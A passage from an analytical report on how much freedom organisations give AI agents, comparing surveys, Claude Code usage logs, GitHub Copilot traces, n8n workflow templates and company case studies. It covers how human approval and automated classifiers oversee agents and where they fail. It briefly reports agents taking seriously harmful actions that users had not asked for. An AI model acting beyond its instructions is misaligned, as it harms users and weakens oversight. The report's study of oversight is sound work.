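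The 57.3% comes from LangChain, and the 11% from an article on agentic strategy by the consultancy Deloitte. The 5% comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) describes the report's findings. The 2% comes from *Rise of agentic AI* (2025), by the consultancy Capgemini's research arm, the Capgemini Research Institute. Solozobov attributes the 24% to *How Agentic AI Reshapes Your Enterprise*, a 2025 report by the research firm Forrester, but doesn't give the question or the sample.

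| Publisher | Figure | Who or what it describes | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 57.3% | 1,340 volunteers, half at firms with under 100 staff | agents running in production |
| Forrester, as cited by Solozobov | 24% | not given | not given |
| Deloitte | 11% | organisations, number not given | agentic systems in active use in production |
| MIT Project NANDA, as reported by THE Journal | 5% | organisations | enterprise-grade generative AI systems in production |
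| Capgemini | 2% | 1,500 executives at firms with revenue over $1 billion | agents deployed at full scale |

Capgemini's 2% leaves out most of the firms that were using agents. A further 12% had deployed them at partial scale, 23% had launched pilots and 61% were exploring. The figure to compare with LangChain's is therefore 14%, which Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of AI* (2025) also reports. Even 14% overstates use among large firms in general because, according to Sogeti, a Capgemini company, every firm in the survey had already started to explore agents.

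Project NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI systems, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. Some of these systems may be agents, but many are not, so the 5% is not a figure for agents specifically. Nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Headlines reported the result as a 95% failure rate for AI pilots, though by NANDA's numbers a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to production. Fortune (2025) complained that investors had treated the study as an indictment of AI as a whole, and pointed out that NANDA exists to design protocols for an internet full of autonomous agents. NANDA's main explanation, that most current systems don't learn from feedback, may be right, but it also supports the case for the new architecture NANDA is promoting.

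Besides the 11%, Deloitte found that 14% of organisations had a system ready to deploy, 38% were running pilots and 30% were exploring. The figures come from a 2025 survey that was still awaiting publication, so the article gives no sample size. Deloitte's 11% is close to Capgemini's 14%, which makes some sense because both consultancies asked about adoption by whole organisations.

Forrester's public summary from the following year, *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), gives no production percentage to compare with the 24%. It reports only that three-quarters of enterprise leaders are adopting agentic AI and that a small minority have it in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots. Because the 24% comes without a survey question or sample, it does not belong in any comparison.

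LangChain's much higher figure reflects who answers a public survey from a company that sells tools for building agents. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in technology. The survey counted a start-up with one agent the same as a bank with a hundred, and LangChain did not define "in production", whereas Pan and colleagues required live use by the intended users. The software marketplace G2 also found 57%, from more than 1,000 business decision-makers, according to TechIntelPro's *G2 2025 AI Agents Report* (2025). The match gives only limited support to the figure, because respondents to both surveys could have counted anything with a chat window as an agent.

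In ChapsVision's survey, the share of executives with agents in production depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Of the executives surveyed, 76% said they had agents in live production, but when ChapsVision asked what those systems did, only 24% had deployed one that carries out tasks autonomously, including 10% with several agents working together. Only 13% said they could easily tell a real agent from a chatbot with a new label. The 76% comes from the survey's chart, which also shows 51% calling themselves "scaling" or "mature". The text swaps the two figures, but the chart must be right. ChapsVision also says that 46% of the scaling and mature firms run true agents. If those firms were 76% of the total, 35% of all firms would run true agents, which is more than the 29% that report having any, pilots included.

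The same answers provide a rough check on Pan and colleagues' finding that 16 of 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows. ChapsVision ranked AI that follows prescribed paths below a true agent, a distinction close to the one between a workflow and an open agent loop. Of the executives, 71% said their company's most advanced system was a workflow of this kind or something simpler, such as an assistant that answers questions. A company with thirty workflows and one open loop would count among the other 29%, so the share of individual systems without an open loop is presumably higher than 71%.

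### Newer numbers from 2026

The broadest recent survey is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), which had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of the world economy to adjust for differences in response rates. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Because McKinsey repeated its question, the change is more informative than the level, and it suggests that agents spread quickly through large firms and hardly at all through small ones. The published results don't cover how much agents may do without a person, so more companies could be using agents under the same limits as before.

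Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports on a survey of 501 American leaders whose organisations were all at least piloting agents between April and June. Of these, 42% had tested or deployed agents, 43% had deployed them across more than one function, and 15% had scaled them in a coordinated way across the business. The three shares add up to 100%, so they are probably stages, and the 42% is probably the share at the first stage rather than an overall adoption rate. The results also don't show that Deloitte's production rate has risen from its earlier 11%, because the new survey left out everyone who wasn't already running a pilot.

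These leaders expect the limits to loosen. 61% think most of their agents will be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, although 70% say they can't yet trust and govern agents. The leaders Dynatrace surveyed expect people to keep a larger role, doing half the work in computer operations and routine customer support and 60% in other business tasks. Both groups are forecasting their own behaviour, which executives do badly. McKinsey found that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% of respondents in companies using AI reported that it had.

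### What the agreement is worth

LangChain and Dynatrace both sell tools for monitoring agents. LangChain's survey pages end with an advertisement for LangSmith, its product for monitoring and testing agents, and Dynatrace's report ends with an offer of a free trial. Each company gains if readers believe that everyone is deploying agents and that nobody can yet control them properly, and both surveys' results support that belief. This doesn't make the answers false, but it affects which questions the companies ask and which results they emphasize. The finding on restricted permissions is weak evidence against bias because LangChain, though it wants people to build agents, also sells the means to restrict them.

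The sellers' commercial interest is clearest in how they explain the caution. Dynatrace concludes that companies need observability to act as a "control plane" for agents. ChapsVision, which sells enterprise search software, finds that agents lack good access to company knowledge. Deloitte, which advises on reorganising businesses, finds that companies must redesign their processes. HFS Research, in a study with the IT services company Infosys, surveyed more than 500 decision-makers at very large companies and concluded that the structure, governance and trust around work constrain autonomy. These explanations may all be true, but each seller finds that the obstacle is the lack of what it sells, so the surveys are poor evidence about why companies limit agents.

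The industry surveys are better evidence that companies do limit agents. People in Pan and colleagues' networks might share unusual habits, but the industry surveys reached a wider range of people. LangChain's respondents are mostly technology workers, many at tiny companies. Dynatrace's are executives at large firms in 15 countries, and Gartner's manage business software. All three groups describe agents that mostly work under supervision or without permission to change much, so the caution is unlikely to be peculiar to one research team's contacts.

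The surveys' agreement is weaker evidence because they share some weaknesses. Most publishers sought out people who already work on agents, and none checked the answers against logs. Respondents to different surveys also have similar reasons to distort their answers in the same direction. ChapsVision suspects that executives exaggerate their progress because they think their competitors are ahead. Those executives also have reason to say that people check the agents' work, because it sounds responsible. Surveys like these would agree with one another even if reviewers approved most of the work with little scrutiny.

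## How much freedom do people give coding agents in use?

Usage logs record what agents did, so they avoid the surveys' main weakness, which is relying on people's estimates. The best logs come from coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files and run commands. These logs cover only part of agent use, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study, and no other industry accounted for more than a few percent. But they show how long coding agents work, how often people interrupt them, and how both have changed.

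### Forty-five seconds or forty-five minutes

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer types a request, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects it fell because its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work tasks instead of hobby projects.

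Anthropic's summary that Claude Code is working autonomously for longer applies to the longest turns, about one in a thousand. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If the longest turns were spread evenly across sessions, roughly one session in 250 would contain one.

Later figures also show many short turns and a few long ones. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records that an engineering analytics company collected up to April 2026, puts the median running time at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes. But these times include periods when the agent is idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another did little except check something every ten minutes. Running time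 can also understate how much an agent does, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

### From approving to interrupting

When Anthropic gathered its data, Claude Code by default asked for permission before every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users could turn the requests off, which the February study calls full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

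Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while experienced users more often let the agent run, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

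Not every interruption is supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses shorten runs even when no one has set a limit. It is unclear how many were necessary.

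The rise in auto-approval is hard to interpret because the left end of the curve includes everyone who tried the product, while the right end includes only its heaviest users. The curve covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been willing to auto-approve the agent's actions from the start. Some of the increase probably comes from people learning to trust the agent, and some from casual users dropping out. The default setting also matters, because new users who dislike the permission requests have to find out how to turn them off.

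### A million tool calls

Claude scored 998,481 tool calls for autonomy and risk, all made by customers' own agents through Anthropic's public developer API. Anthropic estimates that 80% of these calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

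Claude made these classifications by reading the instructions and conversation around each call. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they validated the method on internal data where possible. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript may include a person's message only because the agent's job is to moderate it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

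These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement visible in API traffic. If an insurer's agent drafts a decision and a nurse signs it in another program, Anthropic doesn't see the nurse's approval. Some errors make the figures too high and others make them too low, and there is no good way to tell which are larger.

The unit is also a single tool call, so a coding agent that makes 200 calls counts 200 times and a support agent that makes two counts twice. Executives told Dynatrace that people verify 69% of decisions. The 73% is similar but measures something different, since a person can be involved in a conversation without checking anything.

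Counting by call makes irreversible actions look rarer than they might to someone running an agent. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, about a third of 50-call runs would include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). They surely cluster in certain kinds of agent, so the true share of runs is probably lower. Anthropic can't calculate it because it can't reliably link separate API calls into sessions.

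People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who delegate more, bring the complex tasks. If people limited agents mainly because they doubted the model, we would expect them to be more involved where the model is most likely to fail.

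### Is there an overhang?

Anthropic concludes from the Claude Code data that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, unreliable models are not the main reason for the limits, at least in coding.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. The argument is that if the models' ability determined how long they ran, these turns should have jumped with each stronger model. Something else must therefore have kept them short, such as users' trust, the size of the tasks users chose, or the design of the product. As that constraint loosened, existing models did more.

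Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

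Better models could have caused the increase even though the curve is smooth. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week. Jellyfish Research also suggests that users may need several weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would make the increase gradual. It reports that the longest turns with Opus 4.6 held at 70 to 100 minutes, while those with its successor, Opus 4.7, spiked above 150 minutes and then settled near 90. Because they settled within the older model's range, the spike may only reflect enthusiasts testing a new product, but it does show that a release can affect the longest turns.

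Changes in the user base can also move the 99.9th percentile. A few thousand newcomers who like to leave an agent running could raise it even if no existing user changed their behavior, and the growth in users after January may have lowered it. Anthropic says it measures the net result of all these changes. Evidence of an overhang would have to show the same people extending more trust to the same model. The auto-approval curve comes closest, but it has the drop-out problem described above.

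The figures for Anthropic's staff may even support the opposite conclusion. Stronger models came out between August and December. If unreliable models had been the constraint, we would expect stronger ones to make the agent succeed more often and people to intervene less as a result. The figures also depend on Claude's judgment of how hard each task was and whether the agent succeeded.

METR's five hours is how long a task would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the model runs. A model that worked ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, and the gap would disappear. Anthropic warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest practice lags behind capability.

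METR's estimate is also based on a 50% chance of success. Developers who will have to maintain the code have good reason not to delegate tasks that fail half the time. Sensible users would therefore probably delegate smaller tasks than METR's estimate suggests, even if they knew exactly what the model could do.

Researchers could put both measures on one scale. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read transcripts of agents' work and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, which is accurate enough to tell a ten-minute task from a five-hour one. Applying the method to a broad sample of Claude Code turns would show how difficult the tasks people delegate are.

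Anthropic sells both the model and the agent, so it gains if customers decide they can safely delegate more. It also uses the findings to argue against regulations that would require a person to approve every action. In its favour, it reported the decline after mid-January and several flaws in its own estimates. But nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

A modest version of the overhang claim seems right, because how long an agent runs depends on habits, settings and the task as well as on the model's ability. The stronger claim is that users could safely give agents much more freedom. That depends on how often things go wrong when they do, which turn lengths don't measure.

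### Ten steps by whose count?

The February study measures turns in minutes, so its results can't be compared with the survey finding that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps. Anthropic's June study counts actions instead. Between October 2025 and April 2026, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Three logs from outside Anthropic allow a check. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real sessions to build tests of agents' bad behaviour. Its Claude Code sessions averaged 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user-written turns, or about nine calls per turn, though most ran on models from the Chinese company ByteDance rather than on Claude. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published records of their own daily use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering 43 developers. The largest log by far, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*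 (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), covers 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot's agent in code editors over one week in June 2026. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so this log is not independent of the industry.

| Log | Sessions | Mean tool calls per user request | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June study | about 400,000 | about 10 (all actions) | not given |
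| Min and colleagues, Claude Code only | 75,076 | 9.0 | not given |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | 7.6 | 4 |

The means are all close to ten across different products, models and users, but a few long runs pull them up. The median request in TraceLab needed two tool calls, while one in ten needed 30 or more and one in a hundred needed at least 113. In about a fifth of Copilot's turns, the model answered without using any tools. Another 9% of turns got stuck in repeated failures and typically made 36 model calls, so a long run doesn't always mean the task was ambitious.

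How closely these figures match the survey also depends on what counts as a step. Pan and colleagues count both model calls and tool calls. By that count, the average Copilot turn has about 14 steps (6.6 model calls and 7.6 tool calls) and the average TraceLab request has nearly 20. The typical request has fewer than ten, with about four in TraceLab and eight or nine in Copilot.

The survey asked how many steps an agent *can* take before it needs the user, while the logs record how many it did take. Claude Code and Copilot can run for more than a hundred steps, so a developer describing either one in the survey could reasonably have ticked "hundreds" or "no limit", even though most of the agent's turns end within ten. The similar numbers are therefore partly a coincidence. But the logs do support one doubt about the survey, that many short runs may come from small requests rather than from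 a deliberate limit.

Counting tool calls per prompt also overstates how far an agent gets without a person when permission requests are switched on. A developer might click "approve" six times during a turn of nine tool calls, but the turn still counts as one unbroken run.

In Anthropic's June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. How much an agent does per request varies with the user. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of the execution, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. It took about five actions per prompt for novices at the task and about 12 for experts. When Anthropic compared people doing similar work with the same family of models, Claude still took about 9% more actions for each of the four steps up from novice to expert.

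Compared with the smooth curve, this is better evidence that something besides the model limits autonomy. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they worded their requests, and a precise request may simply involve more work.

### Cloud agents get their review at the end

GitHub also runs Copilot as a cloud agent. A developer assigns it a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and it works in a temporary sandbox without needing approval for each command. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's developers can discuss, amend, merge into the project's code, or reject.

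*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 cloud sessions on public projects from May 2025 to September 2026, nearly all of them Copilot's. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, and each session is a single run in response to one request. TraceDance sessions averaged 52.4 calls, but each is a whole conversation in which the user writes almost six times. The cloud agent therefore makes about five times as many calls before it reports back as the agents in TraceDance do.

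The difference in running time between assigned issues and editor prompts is larger still. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) followed 7,581 pull requests from August to November 2025, each started by assigning Copilot an issue. The first run had a median of 35 rounds of reasoning and action and lasted 14.9 minutes. In the editor, Copilot's median turn was 63 seconds, even though that figure is from June 2026 and so mostly reflects newer models. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since an assigned issue is a whole job and an editor prompt may be a quick question. But the sandbox also makes a long run less risky, because a mistake doesn't affect anything important until someone merges it.

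In 58% of the pull requests that Sohail and colleagues followed, nobody asked Copilot for more work after its first run. Developers closed 38% of those requests without merging them, and added their own commits to 38% of the ones they merged. They merged the remaining 1,700 or so, 22% of all the pull requests, without asking for or making any changes.

When developers asked for changes, they usually did so about twice, and after the first request the agent's next run was about half as long. They merged 78% of these pull requests, compared with 62% of those where they asked for no changes. This doesn't prove that the feedback improved the work, since developers may not bother to comment on a hopeless attempt. In one case, Copilot edited the wrong file. The developer told it to undo everything, pointed it to the right file, and merged the result. In another, Copilot changed 14 files, and the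 developer closed the pull request without comment and later solved the problem by editing two files.

People still approve the work, but at the end of the run instead of during it. In AgentLogs, about 42% of sessions began when someone mentioned the agent in a comment or review on a pull request, which means much of the agents' work follows from people checking earlier work. Cloud agents are still uncommon on public projects: Richards and colleagues searched 1.86 million repositories and found cloud agent tasks in only about 2% of them.

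### What an approval is worth

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

By contrast, very few respondents to LangChain's 2024 survey let an agent read, write and delete freely. LangChain asked professionals about any kind of agent, while Anthropic recorded what developers do with a coding tool. The difference shows that survey results for all agents understate the freedom that coding agents get, but not that the people in the survey have loosened their limits.

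An approval rate of 97% could mean that almost everything the agent proposes is fine, or that people have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Anthropic later tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check on each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

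The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers are probably more careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even allowing generously for all this, asking a person to approve each action limits an agent much less than the settings suggest. Companies that say in surveys that people approve their agents' actions may have less control than they think.

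On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, the classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At first, large corporate customers kept the old default unless they opted in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

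Developers who had never changed the setting went from approving every command to approving very few, whether or not they trusted the agent more than before. So since August, the share of sessions that run without human approval has depended less on users' trust and more on what Anthropic considers safe enough to ship.

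## Do published workflows and single-company systems carry the same limits?

n8n, a platform on which people automate tasks with little programming, does the opposite of Claude Code's original default: a workflow runs without asking anyone unless its author adds an approval step. Few of the authors who share their workflows publicly do so. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 shared n8n workflows that use language models. They found a person between the model and an outside action in only 167 of them, or 2.8%.

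The published n8n workflows include much less approval than the surveys suggest, even though their creators set the order of steps in advance, as did 16 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. But an n8n file records a design, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the workflow or who checked the results in another program.

### Reading a workflow from its file

n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists its steps, their settings and the connections between them. One template checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. A model sorts each new message into a category such as urgent or billing, another model call writes a reply using instructions for that category, and the workflow saves the reply as a draft. The template's author chose this order, and the model supplies only the category and the text.

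Tang and colleagues took templates from n8n's public library, kept those with at least one language model component, and removed duplicates and templates that did nothing. They then had a DeepSeek model label the main task of each. Writing text was the most common task, at 31.1% of workflows, followed by extracting information, at 18.3%. Planning or agentic execution, which they define as multi-step reasoning, tool selection and execution, was third, with 999 workflows, or 16.6%. The researchers checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 192.

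About five in six of the workflows therefore use the model mainly for a narrower job inside a fixed sequence. The study gave each workflow only one label, though, so a workflow that mainly writes text may still contain an agent that picks its own tools. The study also counted 8,849 AI configurations, each made up of a model and whatever the workflow's author attached to it. At least 1,712 of them (19%) include tools.

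### From the model to an outside action

Tang and colleagues sorted the steps by function to find out whether the model's output could lead to an action on an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database. Some steps run a model, some take these outside actions, others parse, validate or branch, and a few wait for a person. A program started at each model step, followed the connections forward for up to six steps looking for an outside action, and recorded the steps it passed on the way.

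| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, validation or branching, but no person | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| No such step and no person | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person | 167 | 2.8% |
| The program found no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| The program found no model step to start from | 372 | 6.2% |

In 68.3% of the workflows, the model's output can reach an outside service without any approval that the program could detect. Some of the 167 workflows in the "person" row may also sometimes act alone, because the program put a workflow there if any of its paths included a person.

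The first row may sound more reassuring than it should, because a step that strips stray formatting from the model's reply counts the same as a step that checks an amount against the company's records. Tang and colleagues describe one template with serious checks. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, software converts it to text, and Claude extracts the vendor and the amounts. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. If the result is ambiguous, a person decides whether to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. These checks would catch a duplicate, but a plausible wrong amount on a new invoice would probably get through.

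### Could the program have missed the people?

The program looked for steps of a type that n8n uses for approval, or for phrases such as "wait for approval". But n8n's guide to human oversight explains that an ordinary Slack, Gmail or Microsoft Teams step can also send a message and pause until someone clicks a button. The program could have missed such a step if the workflow's author didn't label it as an approval, and might even have counted the message asking for permission as the outside action.

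Drafts are harder to classify. The Gmail template only drafts replies, and a person has to open and send each one. This limit resembles Safin and Balta's "write staging", and it may protect customers better than an approval button would. But the published rules don't distinguish saving a draft from sending an email, so the program probably counted this template among those that act without a person.

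The path-tracing program may also have missed agents' use of tools. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes a review step that an author can place between an agent and a particular tool. When the agent asks to use the tool, the workflow pauses, and a reviewer sees the tool's name and proposed input before approving or denying the request. n8n's files use different connections for an agent's tools than for the order of steps. Tang and colleagues separate the two kinds when they study workflow structure, but they don't specify which kinds the program followed. If it followed only the order of steps, it missed these approvals, but it also missed the unapproved actions that agents take through their tools.

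The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program traced them correctly. If those 200 were a random sample with no missed approvals, the share of all workflows with a missed approval is probably below about 1.5% (3/200), which would bring the total to at most 4.3%. The hand check doesn't settle the question of drafts, since the researchers presumably applied their own definitions. Explicit approval steps are almost certainly rare in these templates, but it is less certain that the model's output takes effect before anyone has seen it.

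### A template is not a deployment

Many people publish templates as tutorials or starting points. Some templates may never have run on real data, and a company that downloads one can add its own approval step without anyone outside knowing. Authors also have a practical reason to leave approval out, because the step needs a reviewer and a channel, which will be different at another company. The sample excludes workflows that companies build and keep private, so the 2.8% is a poor estimate of how many production workflows require approval.

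Many of the actions may also be harmless. An outside action can be a payment, a new row in a spreadsheet, or a summary posted to a team's own channel. n8n's guide recommends skipping review when an action is easy to reverse, or when the output is internal and a mistake would do little harm. Tang and colleagues did not grade the actions by risk, so there is no way to tell how many of the 4,101 workflows that can act without a person should have involved one.

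The guide also tells authors to start with more review than they think they need and then reduce it. It treats a 99% approval rate as a strong signal that the step can run unattended, with occasional spot checks. A workflow might therefore lack an approval step because its author removed it after careful review. But, as with Claude Code's permission requests, a rate that high could also come from a reviewer who has stopped reading.

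### What happens when something goes wrong

Of the 6,003 workflows in the study, 1,829 (30.5%) use at least one of n8n's mechanisms for handling failures. Some are settings that let a step retry, carry on after an error, or produce output even when it has no data. Others are steps that halt the workflow with an error message or start a separate workflow when something fails.

Much of this error handling is unrelated to the model, since other components, such as an email server, can fail too. Tang and colleagues therefore traced backward from each error-handling step or setting until they reached a model, a tool or another error handler, and linked the error handling to the model only if they reached a model first. This left 684 workflows, or 11.4%.

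The most common error-handling settings mostly keep the workflow running. The researchers counted 2,608 settings that control what a step does after an error, usually letting the workflow continue, along with 1,854 retries and 1,575 settings that force a step to produce output. Only 111 steps stop the workflow deliberately, and only 100 start a separate workflow for errors. Continuing after an error is more convenient, but people may not notice the error. None of these mechanisms responds to a well-formed wrong answer, such as an angry complaint filed under "general inquiry", because n8n treats the step as successful.

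Tang and colleagues conclude that fallback paths, repair loops and human approval steps are all relatively uncommon, but they publish a share only for approval steps. A fallback path sends the work down another route when the model fails, and a repair loop sends a bad output back for another attempt. The 684 workflows are the closest available figure for both, though they include simple retries. The study also found cycles in 18.9% of workflows, but many of these cycles may just process a list one item at a time.

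### Fixed steps without supervision

Practitioners and executives tend to describe fixed steps and human checking as parts of one cautious approach, but the n8n templates mostly fix the steps and leave out the checking. The two limits protect against different errors. The Gmail workflow can't delete the inbox because its fixed steps don't include deleting anything, but the model can still write a rude reply.

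The purpose of such a workflow may even be to run without a person present. Someone who asks a chat assistant a question is there to read the answer, but a workflow that checks an inbox every 15 minutes is useful because nobody has to be there. This may partly explain why the templates look so different from the tool calls in Anthropic's data, 73% of which seemed to have a person involved in some way.

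The share with approval is very different if one counts software that *can* ask for it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the code and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity). At least 143 (91%) had approval or authorization controls, and at least 107 had some form of sandbox or isolation.

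Some of this 91% has nothing to do with people, because the category includes authentication, in which a program must present a secret key before it can use the agent's interface. More importantly, a project counts if its code contains the control, even if every user turns it off. n8n itself would therefore count, because it offers a review step for every tool, yet 2.8% of the shared workflows have a detectable approval step before an action. Dai and colleagues also list 123 projects in which an action that needs permission in one mode might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode. They present these as places to check, not as confirmed flaws.

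### Tencent's decision points

Company reports can describe what templates leave out, such as who reviews the work and when. In *RecSys Factory*, Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) describe a platform they built at the Chinese technology company Tencent to help staff run recommender systems, which choose the offers each customer sees. Preparing such a system involves collecting samples, combining the data, training a model and evaluating it, in that order.

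Ao and colleagues keep that order in code and let a language model decide only at certain points. They call this "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". An engineer types a request into the company's chat, a model picks one of 29 prepared procedures, and code runs it. If training fails, a model reads the logs, suggests a cause and proposes new settings. The operator gets a card with the diagnosis and can approve the settings, reject them or supply others. When the model's confidence is below 0.4, the operator has to write the settings by hand.

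The model does even less in one of the three business lines. A campaign manager might ask what would happen if an item's weight in the ranking rose from 0.45 to 0.80. The system recalculates the ranking for about 12 million samples and reports the expected change in revenue. The manager then decides whether to change the weight.

The numbers in the report cover very little of the human role. Over 78 days, from April to July 2026, the platform ran 1,624 tool commands, of which 78.6% succeeded. Two developer accounts issued all of them, and more than half were database reads. Ao and colleagues point out that some "failures" were checks that correctly found the data had not arrived yet. Without those, the success rate would be about 84%. Neither rate shows whether the model made good decisions.

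They tested the approval cards separately, in an eight-day pilot in March with 16 runs and two test accounts. Nine runs finished, and one stalled because nobody answered the card. The report also describes operators approving retries as part of their day, but the cards had not yet been rolled out to real operators, so there is no evidence yet of how often operators approve the model's suggestions, or how often they are right to. The authors acknowledge relying on memory for their claim that the time to set up a new business line fell from about 14 days to three.

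Ao and colleagues do explain why they would keep the cards. Some of the model's diagnoses made sense but broke business rules that it couldn't see. They also reject asking a person only when the model is unsure, because each fix changes systems that other teams share, and if something breaks later, the company needs a record of who approved the change. They might let the model handle more cases alone as its confidence becomes a better guide, but they don't plan to remove the cards.

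### Zafin's 2.9 interventions

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) presents data from 49 real requests for new features. Zafin, a Toronto company that makes software for banks, used its agent platform to carry them out in two of its own products, one that calculates prices for bank accounts and other services and one that helps bankers negotiate deals. The platform fixes the order of steps and the points where people can review the work. Within a step, the agent chooses its own approach but must produce the evidence the step requires, such as test results. Reviewers can send work back at intake, after planning and at the end, and an agent that finds a request ambiguous can stop and ask.

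| | Pricing | Negotiation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Human interventions, mean | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Human interventions, median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cycles, mean | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Cycles, median | 5 | 4 | 5 |

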